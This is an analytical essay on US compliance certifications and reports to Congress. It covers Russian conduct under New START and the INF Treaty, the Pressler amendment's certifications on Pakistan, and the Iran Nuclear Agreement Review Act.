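In summer 2022 the United States asked to resume inspections, but Russia resisted, complaining about its own inspectors' access to American sites. In November Russia called off a consultative commission meeting in Egypt, according to the Arms Control Association.

Michael McCaul (2023), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another Republican chairman in the House then asked the administration for a special report on whether Russia was in noncompliance or material breach, and whether it had exceeded any of the treaty's limits since 2020. They requested a reply by 31 January, when the annual report was already due.

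The State Department sent Congress its annual report that day and wrote that it could not certify Russian compliance. It found that Russia had broken its obligations by refusing inspections and the commission meeting.

The department was less sure about warheads. It could not determine that Russia had stayed within the 1,550 limit throughout 2022, because Russia's declared total was very close to the limit and there were no spot checks (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). But it assessed that Russia was likely under the limit at the end of the year (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). The institute called this confidence "wishful thinking".

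The two passages are consistent because one covers the whole year and the other only its last day. A country's count of deployed warheads changes during the year. For instance, it falls when a submarine unloads its missiles for long maintenance and rises when the submarine returns to service. A country that stays just under the limit could therefore exceed it for a few weeks without planning to cheat.

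Russia's foreign ministry rejected the report on 8 February. It ruled out concessions until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation, and formal notice followed a week later. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's terms for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. He promised that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits in the meantime. Neither demand concerned the State Department's report, so the finding probably did not cause the suspension, but it did not bring the inspectors back.

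### Countermeasures and later reports

The United States responded to Russia's suspension of the treaty with countermeasures, a legal term for withholding what a country owes under an agreement in order to push a violator back into compliance. It stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data as of 1 March 2023 and began withholding notifications on 1 June, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). It considered the suspension legally invalid, so in its view the treaty still bound both countries. In 2024 it disposed of six land-based missiles and the first stages of eight submarine missiles in ways the treaty recognised.

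The State Department sent its last published report to Congress on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. It found that Russia had failed to:

- allow inspections
- attend the consultative commission
- send notifications
- update its data
- discuss exchanges of telemetry

These were all failures to provide information. The department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern, not a violation. Two years earlier, it had thought Russia was likely under the limit at year's end, so its confidence had fallen, which was the kind of change McCain had wanted reported.

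In March 2023 Russia promptly rejected an American proposal for an emergency meeting of the commission. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would observe the limits, but it declined to discuss American concerns or provide information that might have eased them.

### Could anyone still certify effective monitoring?

Condition 2 required the president to certify every year that American monitoring was good enough. Obama's 2011 certification appears to be the last whose text is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether presidents kept certifying this after inspections stopped.

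The wording of Condition 2 left some room for interpretation because it referred to the verification activities "provided for" in the treaty, not to those that Russia permitted. An official could have argued in 2024 that the treaty still provided for 18 inspections a year. But that reading would have made the annual certification pointless, since senators wanted it to learn whether monitoring had got worse.

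A more honest official might have wanted to certify only the "timely warning" half of the sentence. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), each country could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, using its own satellites and sensors. Confidence about deployed warheads would decline without notifications and inspections. But a breakout big enough to threaten the United States would probably involve many missiles and take time, so the claim of timely warning was still defensible in early 2025.

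The claim of "effective monitoring" of compliance was much harder to defend. The department was telling Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to one of the treaty's three central limits, and that national technical means alone could not supply some of the missing information. Under Nitze's definition, an official could still have called monitoring effective by arguing that a few extra warheads made no military difference. But senators would have had to read that certification alongside the annual report to understand how limited the assurance was.

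### Why the finding did not end the treaty

The conditions were not part of the treaty, so a missing certification did not change either country's obligations under it. To withdraw, the United States would have had to give Russia three months' notice. In a declaration, the Senate had asked only for consultation before withdrawal, and the committee acknowledged that this could not affect the president's constitutional powers.

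Under Condition 10, a president who could not certify Russian compliance only had to explain why. Condition 2 set no consequence for failing to certify that monitoring was effective. Condition 1 required action, but only if the president found a threat to national security. The State Department stated in its 2025 report that it had not found such a threat. It cited Condition 10, although the test comes from Condition 1.

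That judgement is hard to reconcile with Condition 2 of the resolution, which included the Senate's opinion that an inability to monitor Russian compliance "would constitute a threat to United States national security interests". By 2025 the department reported that Russian violations had weakened its ability to verify the warhead limit but posed no current threat. The department could reply that weakened monitoring is not an inability to monitor, and that the Senate worded this passage as an opinion, even though it placed it among the binding conditions.

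The Senate stated its view even more clearly in Declaration 6. Read literally, the declaration meant that the treaty stopped serving American interests as soon as Russia stopped strictly complying. In January 2023, the Biden administration concluded that the treaty still served those interests, arguing that it still constrained Russia's nuclear forces and gave the United States insight into them.

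### Keeping or abandoning the limits

Supporters of the treaty had always relied on both benefits. In 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told senators that without a treaty Russia would face no limits and the United States would have "no insight" into what it was doing. American planners would then have to guess how many weapons they needed, which would endanger the country if they guessed too low and waste money if they guessed too high. After February 2023 the treaty provided little of that insight, so the case for staying depended mainly on Russia's promise to keep to the limits, and the United States could only partly check its compliance.

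Critics had wanted the United States to leave New START even when inspections were going well. At the 2012 hearing, Lugar said he was deeply concerned about attempts to force a withdrawal or suspension. Kerry complained that those who wanted to withdraw over other disputes with Russia had never explained how knowing less about Russia's arsenal would change its behaviour.

The critics had a better case once Russia had stopped cooperating. Dodge (2023) argued in *On Arms Control and Why New START's Suspension Does Not Really Matter* that arms control only reflects political relations, which Russia had already ruined by invading Ukraine. In January 2026, Brian Mast (2026), McCaul's successor as chairman, and his colleagues wrote that the treaty constrained the United States while Russia repeatedly violated it. Not all critics asked for withdrawal. In early 2023, two Republican chairmen in the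 House and two Republican senators urged Biden to have the Pentagon prepare for a Russian force well above the treaty's limits.

Critics also pointed to China, which was not bound by New START and which the Defense Department expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank in Washington, argued that the United States should change its nuclear posture before agreeing to new limits. The Senate had anticipated the problem in 2010, when it declared that the president should consult it urgently if another country's build-up jeopardised America's supreme interests.

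China's build-up is a stronger reason to give up the limits than Russia's violations were. The limits put the United States at a disadvantage only if it needed more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Blocked inspections did not create that need, and a few extra Russian warheads hardly did, but a large Chinese arsenal in addition to Russia's might. The annual reports covered only Russian compliance, so they could not be used to determine whether China's build-up created that need.

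### After February 2026

The treaty allowed no second extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to its limits for another year. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but in an interview published in January he said "If it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement, according to NTI. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, saw an opening for arms control in Putin's offer and in Trump's complaints about the cost of nuclear weapons.

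On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. His administration wanted talks that included China. Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

The United States and Russia do not appear to have agreed on any monitoring to replace the treaty's. The United States still has its national technical means, but it no longer has the right to inspect Russian bases or receive Russian data. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has also lapsed. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts have suggested a political promise not to interfere.

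The Senate's conditions lapsed with the treaty. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* notes that Congress lost the yearly certification on monitoring, the implementation report and the briefings, and that the public lost the unclassified reports. It suggests that Congress use the annual defence authorisation act to require new reports and certifications before any increase above the treaty's limits. These could cover the cost of an increase and how Russia, China and American allies would probably respond. They would deal mainly with American decisions, whereas the lapsed conditions required presidents to account for Russia's conduct.

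## Did compliance findings lead the United States to leave the INF Treaty?

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, five years after it first reported that Russia had violated it. Trump could cite the compliance findings and use them as a legal ground for suspending the treaty immediately, but they did not oblige him to leave. The United States stayed in New START until that treaty expired, despite Russian violations. The findings also cannot explain the timing of the INF withdrawal, because the State Department had made much the same finding every year since 2014 while two administrations stayed in the treaty. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had wanted to leave since 2011, before the government had publicly accused Russia of violating it.

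### The missile and the findings

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Each country could also test those missiles on land if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American agencies had to work out from a distance what Russia was testing.

In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats explained to reporters how Russia had used the testing rule. Russia first tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile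 that could reach a banned range.

To make the accusation, analysts had to establish that both kinds of test involved the same missile. They also had to estimate its range, which the treaty defined as how far a cruise missile could fly before it ran out of fuel, because a single flight may stop well short of that. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which draws partly on press reports for the early years.

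| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States notices Russian tests of a new cruise missile |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to mention its concerns to Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publishes its first finding of a violation |
| 2015 to 2018 | The department repeats the finding every year |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
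| 29 November 2017 | An American official publicly names it as the 9M729 |
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 December 2018 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

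American monitoring arguably met Nitze's standard, because the administration was briefing Congress about the missile roughly five years before Russia deployed it, which left plenty of time to respond. But the United States lacked a response that changed Russian behaviour.

The 2014 report did not name the missile or give any evidence, and outside experts guessed wrong. Dodge (2015), in the Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, thought it was most likely the R-500 cruise missile. In 2017 the State Department ruled out the R-500 and listed the kinds of information it had given Russia, including test coordinates and the names of the companies involved. That November Christopher Ford, then a National Security Council official, identified the missile as the 9M729 in a speech, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

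The Obama administration responded mainly with diplomacy. Obama wrote to Putin when the first finding came out, and the two governments met in September 2014 without result. In December Gottemoeller told Congress that countermeasures were being prepared, but by February 2015 the administration had postponed them, according to Roll Call's *State Enforces Cold War Nuclear Arms Pact* (2015). Gottemoeller took some comfort from Russia's assurances that it remained committed to the treaty.

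The administration was also slow to use the treaty's Special Verification Commission. Either country could call a meeting and the other had to attend, yet the United States did not call one until the autumn of 2016. It was the commission's first meeting since 2000, and it did not resolve the dispute.

In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that exposure was restraining Russia, because it had not yet deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. The finding may have delayed deployment, but the missile may simply not have been ready earlier. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that Russia tested it again in September 2015.

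### Russia's denials and counter-charges

For years Russia denied having any such missile. After Ford named it, Russian officials acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could reach a banned range. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. According to Coats, Russia still refused to answer questions about the earlier, longer flights from a fixed launcher.

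Russia also accused the United States of three violations, but two of the charges were weak. One concerned old rocket stages that the United States had used as targets in missile defence tests. Some had flown about 1,000 kilometres, but the treaty covered missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and these had never carried warheads. The other was that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. American officials replied that a drone returns to base after releasing its weapons, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself.

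Russia's third charge concerned the Mk-41 launcher, which the United States had installed in Romania for missile defence interceptors and planned to install in Poland. On American ships, the same type of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range that the treaty banned for land-based missiles. The State Department replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment needed to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty counted a launcher as a violation only if it launched a ground-launched cruise missile, which favoured the American reading. But the treaty did not require the land and ship versions to look different from outside, so Russia had little way to check the American assurance.

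In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because, as they correctly argued, looking at a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. They insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. Refusing the exchange also left Russia's most plausible complaint, about the launchers in Romania, unresolved.

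NATO governments took some time to endorse the American finding in full. In October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers stated without qualification that the missile violated the treaty.

### What Congress did with the findings

The Senate did not condition its 1988 consent to the INF Treaty on any certification or compliance report, so members of Congress who wanted to act on the finding needed new legislation. On 30 July 2014, within days of the State Department's report, Mike Rogers of Alabama and two other House Republicans introduced H.R. 5293, the *Consequences for Russia's Arms Control Violations Act of 2014* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014).

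The bill quoted advice from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1988 report on the treaty. The committee advised presidents to keep Congress informed and to raise any questionable activity in the Special Verification Commission. If Moscow had neither stopped the activity nor satisfied American concerns after a sufficient time, and the activity was "militarily significant", the committee said the president should propose "an appropriate and proportionate response". This advice did not bind Obama because it was only in a committee report.

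He had not closely followed the committee's advice, and the bill's sponsors complained that he had never convened the commission. But that advice weakened the sponsors' case for immediate penalties, because the committee had wanted the two countries to discuss the problem in the commission first. The sponsors declared that any test or deployment of a banned missile was militarily significant. But in early 2017 James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wrote that the violation endangered allies and American forces but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

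H.R. 5293, which did not become law, would also have used certification to force a response. It would have required the president to impose sanctions unless he certified within 180 days that Russia was not developing or deploying any system that violated or circumvented the treaty. The sanctions included ending civil nuclear cooperation and barring Russian firms from federal contracts. Obama could not honestly have certified Russia's compliance unless Russia abandoned the missile, so in practice the bill would have required sanctions.

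In December 2014 Congress passed a milder bill, the Ukraine Freedom Support Act. It required the president to report every 90 days on efforts to bring Russia back into compliance, on any deployment, and on whether staying in the treaty still served American security. The provision, section 8929 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, also required a plan for verifying that Russia had dismantled the missiles, including which people inspectors would need to interview. In February 2015 Obama delegated the reports to the secretary of state.

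On that schedule, about 15 reports were due before Trump announced the withdrawal. Each time, the president could have answered that the treaty still served American security, and the law imposed no penalty for doing so. Kingston Reif, an arms control analyst, said at the time that such oversight was not uncommon (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014, *Bill Would Require U.S. to Periodically Examine INF Compliance*).

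That same month, Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for 2015 that keeping the treaty in force was in the national security interest of the United States and its allies. The House had wanted to accuse Russia of a "material breach" and ask the president to consider whether to stay in the treaty, but the final act did neither.

Republicans then tried to make a finding end American obligations automatically. In February 2017 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and four colleagues introduced S. 430, which would have made it US policy to treat Russia's conduct as a material breach. According to LegiScan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Preservation Act of 2017* (2017), the bill would have required the director of national intelligence to judge Russia's conduct every 90 days for five years. If the government determined that Russia had tested, produced or possessed certain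 missiles, the president would have had to suspend the treaty. The bill, which died in committee, would also have blocked spending on any extension of New START until the president certified that Russia had destroyed the missiles.

Later that year the House passed a similar trigger in its defence bill for 2018. If the president determined that Russia had tested or produced a banned missile, or still possessed one, the treaty's ban would no longer have bound the United States under American law. The final act omitted this provision but required the Pentagon to start developing a conventional ground-launched missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed such research as long as the United States did not test or produce a missile.

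Congress went furthest in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. It gave its opinion that Russia was in material breach and that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. It also required the president to determine whether Russia was in material breach and whether the ban still bound the United States under American law. The House had wanted a statement of policy rather than an opinion. The Congressional Research Service observes that the final act's weaker wording left the decision to the president.

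### What did senators know in 2010?

The United States noticed the first tests of the cruise missile in 2008, and the Senate approved New START in December 2010. In February 2014, Republican Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress about the missile in order to protect New START. The next year, Dodge said that the administration "kept the Senate blind".

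Gottemoeller replied in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in late 2015 that officials knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but that the missile could have been a lawful one for ships or aircraft. They learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched.

Gottemoeller had a stake in the matter because she had negotiated New START. Coats had no such stake and worked for a president who was blaming Obama for inaction, yet his description of the tests supports her account. Long flights from a fixed launcher would have looked lawful until analysts connected them with the shorter flights from a mobile one. But Coats did not say when analysts made that connection. If they made it before December 2010, the charge of concealment would be much stronger.

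Senators did receive some secret information about Russian conduct. On 14 July 2010 the Foreign Relations Committee held a top-secret hearing on monitoring New START, with Gottemoeller and intelligence officials as witnesses, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty (Treaty Doc. 111-5)* (2010). Later that month the State Department published its first compliance report since 2005. Seven of the committee's eight Republicans had asked for it, according to Pincus and Sheridan's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*. Gottemoeller (2010) then assured senators that Russia had kept to START's central limits, but this assurance did not cover the INF Treaty.

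On 16 September, when the committee was about to vote on New START, Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, tried to delay the vote because of intelligence that had arrived the day before. He said afterwards that it concerned Russian cheating on arms control agreements, according to the Arms Control Association. Kerry, the chairman, replied that the intelligence did not change the judgement on New START, the Council for a Livable World reported. The intelligence was classified, and neither man publicly connected it with the INF Treaty, so it may or may not have concerned the cruise missile.

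The public record therefore neither shows nor rules out that officials hid a known INF violation from senators before the vote. The administration could still have publicly warned senators about a suspicious missile whose purpose it did not yet understand, but an unexplained test is weak grounds for an accusation.

Dodge also argued that New START would have faced a harder vote if senators had known more. That is plausible, but defeating the treaty would have required seven of its 71 supporters in the Senate to vote no.

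The later delay is easier to criticise. The administration began briefing Congress in late 2011, but it did not raise the matter with Russia until May 2013 or publish a finding until July 2014. It had good reason to protect its sources and to wait until it was confident in the intelligence. But for almost three years, the public could not learn from the annual compliance reports about a concern that officials considered serious enough to tell Congress about.

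### Russia, China or a new adviser?

When reporters in Nevada asked about the INF Treaty on 20 October 2018, Trump first said that Russia had been violating it for years and that he did not know why Obama had not negotiated or pulled out (Trump 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*). Obama's officials had in fact repeatedly tried to negotiate, without success.

The violation alone does not explain why Trump left the treaty that autumn, because he had inherited the finding when he took office 21 months earlier. His administration reviewed the treaty during 2017 and decided to stay. On 8 December it announced a strategy of diplomacy, economic penalties and missile research, meant to bring Russia back into compliance. A senior State Department official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". In its 2018 compliance report, the department still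 offered to discuss any way for Russia to return to compliance.

However, the violation had become more serious. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018. Mattis, who had played down the missile's military value in early 2017, called the situation "untenable" in October 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Trashes Another Treaty* argued that any president would have felt obliged to respond, but that withdrawal was only one of the options.

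People who accepted the finding disagreed about whether to withdraw. In 2014 Stephen Rademaker, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, warned Congress that Russia might welcome an American exit and that the United States should not reward it with one. Russia's defence minister had indeed told Robert Gates in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. Dodge (2017) argued for withdrawal in *Time to Withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, on the grounds that Russia already behaved as if the treaty did not exist, so only the United States was still giving anything up.

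Lugar, who had led the defence of the treaty against Symms's amendments in 1988 and had retired by 2018, called Trump's decision "gravely misguided" (Taheran 2019). Cotton applauded it. Neither doubted that Russia had cheated, so they must have disagreed about whether the treaty was still worth having.

Another reason to leave was China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that limits on land-based weapons were making it harder to keep up with China. Critics replied that the United States could reach Chinese targets from ships and aircraft without breaking the treaty, and that no Asian ally had offered to host new land-based missiles.

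Trump's Nevada remarks suggest that China mattered to him. He said the United States would develop the banned weapons unless Russia, China and others all agreed not to, a condition Russia could not have met alone. By February 2019 the White House formally demanded only that Russia destroy the missiles that violated the treaty, although it also noted that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned range.

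Chinese missiles do not explain the timing either. They had been a well-known argument for leaving since at least August 2011, when Bolton and Paula DeSutter published *A Cold War Missile Treaty That's Doing Us Harm* in the Wall Street Journal. Bolton wanted to leave to counter China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty*. He and the lawyer John Yoo argued for withdrawal again in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

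Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the withdrawal six months later. Reif (2018), in *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*, thought the decision was made quickly and showed Bolton's strong influence. In Moscow that October, Bolton told reporters that the treaty was "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries". He compared the decision to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

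Bolton's arrival fits the timing of the withdrawal better than the compliance finding, Chinese missiles or Trump's election. The evidence is circumstantial, since Trump could have lost patience with Russia on his own after a year of the 2017 strategy. But Bolton had publicly favored leaving for seven years, and the finding gave him a much stronger case than he had in 2011. Without a Russian violation, he would have had to use missiles in Asia to persuade Trump to abandon a treaty that protected Europe, probably over NATO's objections.

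### A record and a legal ground

The treaty let either country leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. A president could decide this without consulting Congress or finding a violation, so Trump might have cited China's missiles alone.

The president needed the finding to suspend American obligations over a material breach, which was faster than withdrawing. The suspension took effect on 2 February 2019, the day the United States gave notice, and freed the country from the treaty's limits six months earlier than withdrawal alone would have.

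The formal finding of material breach also did not produce the decision to leave, because it came afterward. The State Department had reported a "violation" since 2014, but Pompeo declared a "material breach" only in December 2018, six weeks after Trump announced the withdrawal. Congress had required Trump to determine whether Russia was in material breach, but he could have found that it was and stayed in the treaty.

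The yearly findings were more useful for persuading allies. When NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation, they could point to years of American briefings and Russian denials. According to the White House, Trump consulted German chancellor Angela Merkel and other allies before giving Russia its 60-day ultimatum. The allies would have found it harder to support an ultimatum based on a new accusation.

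Once Trump had decided, Congress had no direct way to stop him, but it could refuse to pay for new missiles. The defence authorisation act for 2020 barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on buying or fielding missiles with the ranges the treaty had banned, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress Stalls INF-Busting Missiles & Nuke Treaty Withdrawal* (2019). The same act limited the 90-day reports to the period when the treaty was in force, which had ended four months earlier.

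## What happens when a president reports badly or will not certify?

If a president cannot make a certification that a treaty condition requires, the president usually only has to explain why or consult the Senate. Congress has written harsher consequences into ordinary laws. One law cut off aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Another let Congress vote quickly on sanctions if the president did not certify that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal. These laws were not resolutions of ratification, since both houses passed them and neither concerned a treaty, but they are useful evidence of what might happen if the Senate attached a penalty to a treaty condition.

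A penalty makes a certification matter more, which also gives the president a stronger reason to sign a doubtful one.

| Consequence | Example | What a missing certification sets off | Result if nobody then acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty | Pressler amendment on Pakistan, 1985 | Aid and arms sales stop | The penalty continues |
| Fast-track vote | Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 2015 | Congressional leaders may introduce a bill to restore sanctions and get a quick vote | Sanctions stay suspended |
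| Explanation or consultation | Conditions on New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention | The president explains the problem or consults the Senate | The treaty continues |

### Aid to Pakistan

In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet occupation, while Pakistan was secretly enriching uranium. The Carter administration had suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment plant, but in 1981 Congress let Reagan resume it for five years.

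Congress then tried to continue aid to Pakistan while discouraging it from building a bomb. It passed the Pressler amendment, named after the South Dakota Republican who co-sponsored it, and Reagan signed it on 8 August 1985. According to an extract from Pressler's book published by Penguin India, before Pakistan could receive aid or military equipment in any fiscal year, the president had to certify that it "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its getting one.

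Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes the first certification as factual and the second as a judgement, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid. The wording supports that argument, because a president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a bomb, but not that it had stopped trying to build one. The second certification also matched the administration's existing belief that aid gave the United States influence over Pakistan's nuclear programme.

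Reagan certified on 27 October 1986. About a week later, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence that Pakistan had made dramatic progress towards producing a nuclear weapon.

The evidence was worse the next year. In July 1987 American authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, which is used in nuclear weapons, and a special steel for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show that in August Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, told Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that the United States had information about enrichment above 90 percent, a level suitable for bombs. Zia, who had promised Reagan to stay below 5 percent, laughed off the charge and said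 that the Americans would have to accept his word.

Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to use the certification as leverage. In November he asked Reagan to delay it, since aid deliveries would not restart until December. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying immediately. On 17 December, a jury convicted Pervez on five counts, and Reagan told Congress he had concluded that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

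The certification may well have been true. A country can enrich uranium to weapons grade without having assembled a bomb, and none of these papers shows that Pakistan had one in 1987. But Congress could learn very little from the certification about how close Pakistan was to having a bomb. Reagan argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from going further. The State Department's notes for a congressional briefing that summer gave another reason for continuing aid, which was that a hasty cut-off might weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan.

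Reagan dealt differently with a second law, the Solarz amendment, which required an aid cut-off if a government tried to obtain nuclear materials illegally from the United States. The president could waive this penalty. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Pervez case fell under the law and waived the cut-off. Representative James Leach had warned that the law put the administration "so much on the spot that a national security waiver is virtually inevitable". The Pressler amendment originally had no waiver, so a president who wanted to continue the aid had to sign the certification.

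President Bush certified again in October 1989, in one sentence that closely followed the law's wording (Bush, 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). Some officials later admitted they had known that Pakistan had probably crossed limits that earlier administrations had set, though the law did not mention those limits.

In October 1990 Bush could not certify, and most aid to Pakistan stopped. The United States could no longer deliver 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered, and they were still undelivered when Pressler (1995) raised the matter in the Senate. By 1990 the United States needed Pakistan less, because Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. This may not fully explain why Bush stopped certifying, since he had certified eight months after the Soviet withdrawal. The intelligence may also have become harder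 to explain away by autumn 1990.

Pressler defended his amendment the next year in *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor. "We do not know for certain whether Pakistan possesses a nuclear weapon", he wrote. The amendment stopped aid unless the president could affirm that Pakistan had no bomb, so aid could stop without proof that it had one. Bush proposed dropping the requirement for Pakistan, citing presidential authority, but promised to keep insisting on the same standards.

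Congress softened the penalty over time. In 1995 it exempted most economic aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). After Pakistan tested six nuclear devices in May 1998, Congress let the president waive the Pressler restrictions indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. George W. Bush used that power after the September 2001 attacks, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

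The best argument for an automatic penalty is that it takes effect even if the president and Congress would both rather avoid a confrontation. Bush disliked the Pressler amendment, but the aid still stopped. Pakistan also knew in advance that it would lose the aid if it built a bomb, although it built one anyway. The argument against is that the penalty turned a statement of fact into a decision about the whole alliance. Officials who thought the alliance essential had a strong reason to read "possess" as narrowly as possible. A president who still thought a treaty worth keeping would face the same temptation if a missing certification ended American participation.

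### Iran and the fast-track vote

Barack Obama negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran alongside five other governments and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* gave Congress time to review any such deal before the president could lift sanctions. Once a deal was in effect, the president had to tell congressional committees about a potentially significant breach within 10 days of receiving credible information, and decide within another 30 days whether it was a material breach. The president also had to submit a general report on Iran's compliance every 180 days.

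Every 90 days, the president also had to determine whether he could certify that:

- Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing the agreement"
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured it
- Iran had taken no action that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme
- suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done to end its illicit nuclear programme, and vital to American national security

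Under the last item, a president who thought that Iran was keeping every promise could still refuse to certify because Iran had promised too little.

If no certification came, the leaders of the two parties in each chamber had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The act prescribed the bill's title and almost all its text, leaving a blank for the sanctions laws concerned. In the House, a committee could hold the bill for only 10 legislative days, and floor debate could last only two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster to force a 60-vote threshold, as senators had done in September 2015 to block a resolution against the deal. But the bill would still have needed the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

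Trump certified twice, in April and July 2017, but refused on 13 October. He accused Iran of several violations, including exceeding a limit on heavy water, but he formally refused on the last item, because he did not think the benefits to Iran were proportionate to what it had given up. He also complained about Iranian missiles, Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and the expiry dates of some of the deal's limits. International inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal. According to Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books*, the State Department also affirmed this in its 2018 compliance report.

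The refusal did not restore any sanctions or take the United States out of the deal. It gave the four party leaders in Congress 60 days to introduce the fast-track bill, but none did, although Republicans had majorities in both chambers. Trump had not asked them to. He wanted Congress to toughen the terms, and Republican senators Bob Corker and Tom Cotton worked on a proposal to do so. Their proposal could not have used the fast track because it differed from the prescribed text, and it never reached a vote. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions himself.

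He had been able to do that all along, because the president had to keep renewing the waivers that suspended many of the sanctions. So a president who opposed the deal did not need the fast-track vote, and a president who supported it could veto the result. The vote would have mattered mainly if two-thirds of both chambers had wanted to act on a serious breach and the president had not. In that case Congress could probably have found time to pass an ordinary bill.

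A better argument for the procedure is that it makes it easier for a president to be candid. A president could refuse to certify without automatically wrecking the agreement, and Congress could weigh how serious the problem was before deciding. Reagan had no such option with Pakistan under the Pressler amendment. But the Iran act's drafters undermined this advantage by including a judgement about American interests in the certification. The missing certification in October 2017 did not by itself show whether Iran had cheated or Trump disliked the deal.

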